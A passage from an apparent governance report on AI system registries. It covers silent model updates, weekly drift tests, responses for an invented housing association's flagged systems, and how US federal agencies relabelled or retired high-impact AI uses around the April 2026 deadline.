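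How closely people monitor an agent also varies when its settings stay the same, and a list of permissions would not show this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, monitoring depended on how risky the task felt, how much people trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had.

Sometimes the supplier changes how autonomous a tool is. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, unless the customer had already fixed another setting. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so people no longer approve actions one by one. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. The automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's own test, so the change may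 well have made customers safer. But if a customer had recorded in its registry that a person approved every action, that entry could have become false when the default changed, without anyone at the organisation deciding anything.

### When the model changes without notice

A supplier announced that change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studies changes that providers do not announce. It defines a silent update as one that affects how a system behaves without any disclosure linking the change to a named version and date. The provider may have retrained the model or changed the standing instructions, a safety filter, the available tools, or the rule for choosing which model answers.

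A review of nine companies that develop models and sell access to them found that all nine used names with versions or dates, but only five documented a name that a customer could use to stay on one fixed version. Two published a list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. Seven published safety figures, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one the company had tested.

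A model can change many times under the same general name. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases. A registry entry with "deepseek-chat" in the model field would have looked up to date throughout.

Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, not how often they make silent changes. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. Other researchers have detected changes in behaviour more directly. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes tests from October 2025 in which the chatbot Grok 4 scored a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the website, its scores ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, with no new version documented. The average score through the developers' interface didn't change, so a customer who tested only that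 interface would have missed the change on the website.

Changes can also come and go within days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots every day. Claude Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before its successor came out. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different knowledge cutoff date on certain days, and its other answers changed on exactly those days. A test on one random day would have had a five in seven chance of catching the change in Opus 5 if the day were chosen from that week, and about a one in six chance if it were chosen from that month.

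These are changes in opinions, not in what a system can do, so they aren't evidence of growing autonomy. But the repairs agent acts on its own judgement of urgency. If an update makes it treat broken boilers as routine, its permissions, level and volume will stay the same while tenants wait longer for heating.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for regulators to use. A large change in what a model can do or refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to another component, such as the instructions or tools, would require the provider to log and disclose it. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations. Providers could also learn to do well on a known set of prompts while their models change in other ways.

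The association can't enforce any of this, but it can use the drift test. The keeper could write 20 invented repair requests, agree the right urgency for each with the supervisor, and run them every week in a test copy of the agent that can't book real visits. If an update changed the agent's judgement on 10% of requests like these, there would be an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) that at least one answer changed. The same model can give different answers to the same request, so the keeper should first run the set several times to see how much variation is normal.

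It also makes sense to ask the supplier for a fixed version of the model and for notice before that version is withdrawn. It will eventually be replaced, but the association will know the date in advance. The supplier may still change its own instructions to the model, so the weekly test remains useful.

One change can affect several entries. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that many of an organisation's agents may share an underlying model, so a single flaw can reach all of them at once. If the 20 test requests start returning different answers, the keeper should find every other entry with the same model or supplier and test those systems too, starting with any at level 4.

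## Acting on the gaps that the registry shows

The searches flagged four systems at the housing association: the repairs agent, the lettings agent, the email filter and the photo labels. Somebody now has to decide how to respond to each one.

| Response | When it fits | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Add review | Errors are serious, and people have time to find them | Reviewers' hours, and rejections in the log |
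| Narrow permissions | A few of the system's actions carry most of the risk | IT's list of permissions, and blocked attempts in the log |
| Pause | Harm could happen before anyone fixes the problem | No actions in the log since the pause |
| Retire | Nobody needs the system, or nothing makes it safe enough | Closed accounts |
| Accept with a written reason | Errors do little harm, or a fix would cost more than it saves | A signed reason with an expiry date |

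Editing the entry doesn't close the gap in review. If the head of repairs changes "reviews every booking" to "reviews a sample", the registry becomes accurate, but 1,020 bookings a day still go unchecked.

### Decisions for the four flagged systems

The owner of a flagged system should propose a response but shouldn't make the final decision, because the owner has to spend time on any fix, while tenants bear most of the harm if the system is left alone. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the memo that sets the current US federal rules, takes a somewhat different approach. It tells agencies to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept risks, preferably those who answer for the results of the work. These officials know the system and can act quickly. But for high-impact uses, someone who wasn't involved in development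 must first review the impact assessment, and the official sees any comments before signing.

The association could copy this on a small scale. The owner would propose a response, someone from another team would comment in writing, and the director of operations would decide. The registry keeper would set the deadline and follow up. These decisions are invented.

| System | Decision | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
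| Repairs agent | Review possible emergencies before booking, and accept the rest | Same day |
| Email filter | Send possible emergencies straight to a person, then start checking a sample | Same day, then one week |
| Lettings agent | Stop it closing applications, then recheck recent closures | Same day, then two weeks |
| Photo labels | Accept for a year | End of the month |

For the repairs agent, the booking software holds any visit whose request contains a word such as "gas" or "sparks" until the supervisor or deputy approves it. The two reviewers can still check only 180 requests a day, so 1,020 bookings go unreviewed, as before, but none of them now contains a word on the list. A manager who tracked only the total would miss this improvement. The director should accept in writing that the remaining 1,020 go unreviewed. Otherwise, the next search will flag them again, and nobody will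 know that someone had already considered them.

Emails need to go through the same word list before they reach the filter, so that a report of a gas leak can't end up in "General enquiries". One person also needs to be responsible for what passes between the filter and the repairs inbox. Checking 30 random messages a day would take about ten minutes. If the filter misfiles 2% of its 600 messages, this check has a 45% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>) of finding a mistake on any one day and a 95% chance over five days.

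Nobody on the lettings team had mentioned the lettings agent, so the director should first ask whether the team wants it. If not, IT can retire it. If it does, the agent can keep offering viewings, but an officer should close applications. Even if all 20 of the agent's daily actions were closures, checking them at three minutes each would take an hour a day. Changing the agent's permissions won't help people whose applications it has already closed, so someone should recheck those soon, starting with the latest, because the homes may still be free.

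One sentence is enough to justify accepting the gap for the photo labels: "A wrong label wastes a minute, and staff notice it when they search." Whoever accepts it should also record what would reopen the question, such as using the labels to prove to a tenant that a repair took place.

Each deadline needs a default in case nobody decides. Pausing the system is usually safest, but it can also do harm. If booking a repair by hand takes five minutes, the association would need 100 hours of staff time a day to replace the repairs agent. That system's default might instead be to hold possible emergencies for a person and leave everything else running.

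### The federal deadline of 3 April 2026

The US government tried a similar rule on a much larger scale. Vought's memo gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to put seven minimum practices in place for every high-impact use: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that didn't comply, unless they got a waiver for the missing practices.

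FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their updated inventories. The table shows the clearest cases.

| Agency | What it reported | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine fields for 90 deployed uses, and moved four others to pre-deployment or retired them | Whether the safeguards were new or only the answers |
| Labor | Paused or discontinued every use that fell short | Which uses it had stopped |
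| NASA | Removed non-compliant uses, and had proper guardrails for its one high-impact use | Why the entry for that use still showed unfinished monitoring and no completed independent review |
| State | Decommissioned nothing, though its inventory showed one high-impact pilot as retired | Whether people could appeal against the other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Changed a records system from high-impact to not high-impact | When its one deployed high-impact use would meet the requirements |
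| Energy | Changed two Copilot uses at a national laboratory to not high-impact | Whether anything about the two uses had changed |

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update and didn't respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security had been operating in a limited way for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for other agencies, had published its inventory late and without risk categories, and said it had not had to stop any AI use.

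Stopping a system changes what happens to people, which changing its label may not do. Labor's claim is the strongest in the table by that test, but outsiders can't check it. Labor's earlier inventory didn't include risk levels, so they can't tell which high-impact uses disappeared. The updated inventory has one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

Veterans Affairs is the hardest case to judge. Its deployed uses include tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. Nine fields for each of 90 uses make 810 answers, and the public file doesn't show whether staff copied in earlier assessments or had just done months of testing. The four uses that left deployment are a little clearer because clinicians should have stopped using those tools, but only the activity logs could confirm that they did.

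Energy's two changes may well have been right. Copilot is a general office assistant, and somebody may have labelled it high-impact out of caution. The department also had the only waiver that FedScoop described. Its chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a Los Alamos tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department didn't class that tool as high-impact, so the tool shouldn't have needed a waiver.

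Dates can also cause confusion. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page lists a first release on 10 February, a revised file in one format on 7 April, and a file in another format on 4 May. The two files may no longer match.

### Homeland Security's July update

Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version and found many kinds of change in one file.

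| Use | Change in the record | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score, which rated the risk that people with immigration cases would abscond | Retired | Probably stopped |
| AI-assisted résumé screening | Retired | Probably stopped |
| AskTSA, which sorted and summarised travellers' questions | Entry deleted, with no reason | Unknown |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | Moved from deployed back to pilot, with no reason; safeguard answers deleted | Unknown |
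| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | No longer high-impact, with no reason; safeguard answers deleted | Unknown |
| Consular Consolidated Database, which searches visa applicants' data | No longer high-impact, with a reason | Probably none |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services | Moved from pre-deployment to deployed, with a start date of June 2025 | Started a year earlier |
| Answer Engine, an airport security screening tool | Raised to high-impact, with no reason | Went live on 11 June |

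Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the department, had used Hurricane Score since February 2019. Retiring it is probably the most important change in the update, but the department gave little explanation. It may have stopped because the tool didn't work, because the safeguards were too much trouble, or because another system had replaced it. The reason matters to the people Hurricane Score rated, because if it was replaced, a different tool may now be scoring them.

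The licence plate tool had been operational since September 2025. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, so the return to pilot status could mean that the tool was cut back to a small trial, or only that it was relabelled. Comparing the number of officers with access before and after the change would show which, but the inventory has no field for that. The deleted answers had all been "in progress", so readers lost little information about the safeguards, but they did lose the evidence that anybody had started work on them.

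The traveller identity tool is more worrying because its safeguard answers had previously been filled in. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit, told FedScoop that border officials had done the work and then deleted the evidence. A lower-risk label may have been correct, but that did not justify deleting a finished assessment.

Bowman praised the translation entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps to reduce them. The entry also revealed that ICE had used a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for a year while the public record listed it as not yet deployed. Someone counting changes between January and July would see a new deployment in 2026, although ICE had deployed the tool in 2025.

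Even a completed safeguard answer may describe very little. In January, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), ICE was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, without a finished impact assessment, monitoring protocols, a fail-safe or an appeal process. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the updated entry now includes the statement "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". That answer includes no monitoring results, so readers can't tell from it how good the monitoring is. According to the same entry, ICE doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the models behind the app.

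### Why owners change the label

Owners have a reason to avoid a label that triggers extra work. Vought's memo offers several ways to run a system without following all seven practices, and the easiest is to decide that the system isn't high-impact.

| Route | What it takes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | A written decision by the chief AI officer personally, based on a risk assessment of that system | Unless the officer certifies it again each year |
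| Pilot | Certification by the chief AI officer, and limits on scale and duration | With the pilot |
| New label | A written explanation from an "appropriate agency official" to the chief AI officer | No fixed date |

The chief AI officer can reopen a labelling decision at any time but doesn't have to. To get a waiver, the agency must argue that compliance would make people less safe overall or get in the way of critical work. Few officials would want to sign that argument if they could instead write that a person makes the final decision.

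The January figures fit this account. Homeland Security had 97 active uses that it classed as high-impact or presumed to be, and it decided that 46 of them (47%) weren't high-impact after all. In April, FedScoop found hardly any waivers across the government. Still, the figures don't prove that anyone was avoiding work, because the memo's list of presumed high-impact uses has 15 broad categories, and some tools in them are bound to be harmless.

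The dispute is mostly about the words "principal basis" in the definition of high-impact AI. An owner can argue that the person who reviews the output is the real basis for the decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that people can't unsee an output, and that selecting what to show them is already a judgement. Froude's best example is a surveillance tower that alerts border agents when it detects a person. Homeland Security explained that the AI "merely alerts" them. But agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts largely determine where they go. No officer's judgement applies to the people the tower misses, just as none applies to the unflagged claims in a triage system.

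The US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, has offered a stricter test than whether a person reviews the AI output. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) asks what actually justifies the decision. If an official reads the application and reaches an independent conclusion, the AI output generally isn't a principal basis for the decision. If officials simply ratify the output, it is a principal basis "notwithstanding the nominal review step", and the use must keep its high-impact label. The same applies if the recorded reason for a rejection only repeats the AI's reason.

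The housing association could use that test if its head of repairs argued that the repairs agent was low-risk because two people reviewed it. Only 18 seconds are available per request, and that alone would justify rejecting the argument.

Kupor's purpose, though, was to get agencies to use more AI in hiring. Under the memo, using AI to screen and summarise applications is generally not high-impact if officials review the applications independently. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes the office's chief information officer, Adam Starr, who thought that "overly cautious" agencies were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clear instructions but worried that a tool could strongly influence who gets a job and still escape the safeguards. The experiments on human review support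 that worry. People often adopt wrong suggestions even when they are free to reject them, so an official can sincerely describe a conclusion as independent when the tool influenced it.

### Reasons, second signatures and random checks

The easiest remedy is to require *a written reason for every downgrade*. This would have exposed the gap in the traveller identity entry at once. Homeland Security did give a reason for the visa database, arguing that it was an advanced search tool and not a principal basis for any decision, and critics can at least dispute that. But reasons are easy to copy, and the Justice Department used one sentence for 32 entries. Vought's memo already requires agencies to publish a summary of each decision that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact, with its justification, so the July update also shows that somebody has to enforce such a rule.

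The association could use its form to ask owners whether the system, the criteria, or only their opinion had changed. IT can check a statement like "The agent can no longer close applications", but not one like "A person remains in control".

*A second signatory* makes it harder for one person to approve a convenient label. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) compared several agencies' waiver procedures and found that the General Services Administration sends each request to both its chief AI officer and a board of senior leaders. That is better than one signature, though the chief AI officer also co-chairs the board.

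By contrast, a Homeland Security policy that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Bowman's objection that the privacy and civil rights offices don't independently review these waivers, and that the waivers have no expiry date. The policy requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide rules, so OMB's yearly renewal should still apply to waivers of the seven minimum practices, but not necessarily to waivers of the department's own bans.

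Two people can sign off an entry without each judging it for themselves. When Homeland Security raised Answer Engine's label to high-impact, it answered that an appeal process was "not applicable", even though a screening tool could stop somebody from travelling. Bowman suspected that several people were checking the inventory in different ways and all signing it off. At the association, the second signature should come from somebody who would have to deal with the effects of a wrong label, such as the complaints manager, who would hear from the tenants.

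*Random checks* can test whether an entry is true. In 2024, GAO examined the two cybersecurity uses in Homeland Security's inventory and found that one wasn't AI. Two entries are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the department didn't verify its entries, so it was unlikely to find the mistake itself. Checks also have to test whether the systems follow the rules, because a complete inventory can include systems that don't. EconoTimes reports that in February 2026 GAO found the required information in the department's January inventory. At the time, the Mobile Fortify entry listed several unfinished safeguards.

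Checks deter relabelling only if getting caught costs the owner something. Suppose, with invented figures, that the full safeguards take 40 hours and a note explaining a downgrade takes one. If a check finds the label wrong, the owner has to do the 40 hours after all. Looking only at the time, an owner gains from the wrong label whenever

1 + (chance of a check × 40) < 40

which is true for any chance below 97.5%. Checking one downgrade in ten would hardly matter, because the worst outcome is doing the work late. Now suppose the association also pauses the system until the work is finished, and the owner would give 400 hours to avoid that. The left side becomes 1 + (chance × 440), and the wrong label pays only if the chance of a check is below about 9%. One check in ten is then enough. Both results assume that the checker always recognises a wrong label and that owners think only about their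 own time, and neither is quite true. But they suggest that the consequence matters more than the number of checks.

With 36 entries, the association can check every downgrade and save the random checks for entries that haven't changed. If nine of the 36 had errors, a random check of four entries each quarter would have about a 70% chance per quarter of finding at least one of the nine. The checker should ask for the last real example of the system's work and for the last thing a reviewer rejected.

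Random checks of entries can't find a system that has no entry, such as the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot. Bracken reports that the agency accepted all six of its inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses. But its managers had denied that the pilot was a high-impact use, and agreeing to improve the process doesn't mean that the agency now accepts that label for the pilot.

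The association's registry already weakens the incentive, because its questions about autonomy and review go to every owner, whatever the label. Owners are still somewhat tempted to understate the autonomy level, but IT's list of permissions makes that harder.

### Whether registers make anyone accountable

People have argued since the first public registers about whether publishing a list gives the public any control. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, welcomed the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020) as something other governments could learn from. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2022). They agreed that the registers were informative but doubted that they were a good model for governing AI. The registers covered a limited number of systems, and in their view presenting AI as an ordinary municipal service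 took the politics out of it and encouraged "ethics theater". A city could gain trust by publishing a list without giving residents any power over what was on it. Esther Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study of the Dutch register put the question in its title: *Algorithm registers: A box-ticking exercise or meaningful tool for transparency?*

The US inventory partly answers Cath and Jansen's objection, because it includes some of the government's most disputed systems as well as harmless ones. Their point about control has held up better. Anyone could read in January that Mobile Fortify lacked basic safeguards, but ICE kept using it. The power to stop it came from OMB's memo, and readers of the inventory had no part in deciding whether to do so.

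More recent critics want better entries and more power for the public. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, complain that most federal descriptions are about a sentence long and that agencies rarely consult anyone. They accept that many of the uses could be responsible, including some that sound alarming, but think readers can't tell from the list. They prefer France's 2016 law, which requires that people be told when an algorithm has made an administrative decision about them and lets them appeal to a human reviewer. They also point to Canada, which, in addition to its register, requires a risk assessment and some consultation from the start of a project.

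Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and ICE haven't met even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set. The criticism is serious, but it also supports keeping inventories, because without the January and July versions FedScoop could not have found the deleted answers and critics would have had much less to criticise. Published lists seem to help people who already have some influence, such as journalists, auditors and legislators, more than they help somebody whose face an officer has just scanned.

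It is unclear whether publication makes officials more careful or less candid. Several agencies posted fuller answers around the April deadline, and some may have done so because outsiders would look. But the deadline alone could explain the improvement, since it applied whether or not anyone published. Other changes, such as the deleted safeguard answers and the stock phrases about human control, suggest caution about what to reveal. EconoTimes also mentions an earlier audit by Homeland Security's inspector general, which found 66 uses that the department had listed internally but left off its public list without a formal justification. The department may have had good reasons for keeping some of them secret that nobody wrote down.

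Auditors could test this by comparing the lists that federal agencies publish with the fuller ones they send to OMB. If the answers about safeguards were franker in the lists sent to OMB, publication would be the likely reason. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

The housing association faces the same choice on a smaller scale if it wants tenants to see its registry. Owners would find it much harder to write "Reviewer: nobody" if tenants could read it. The association could keep the full registry internal and, once somebody has decided what to do about a flagged system, publish the original gap alongside the decision. It should also set a deadline for publishing each gap, so that nobody can keep one private by delaying the decision.
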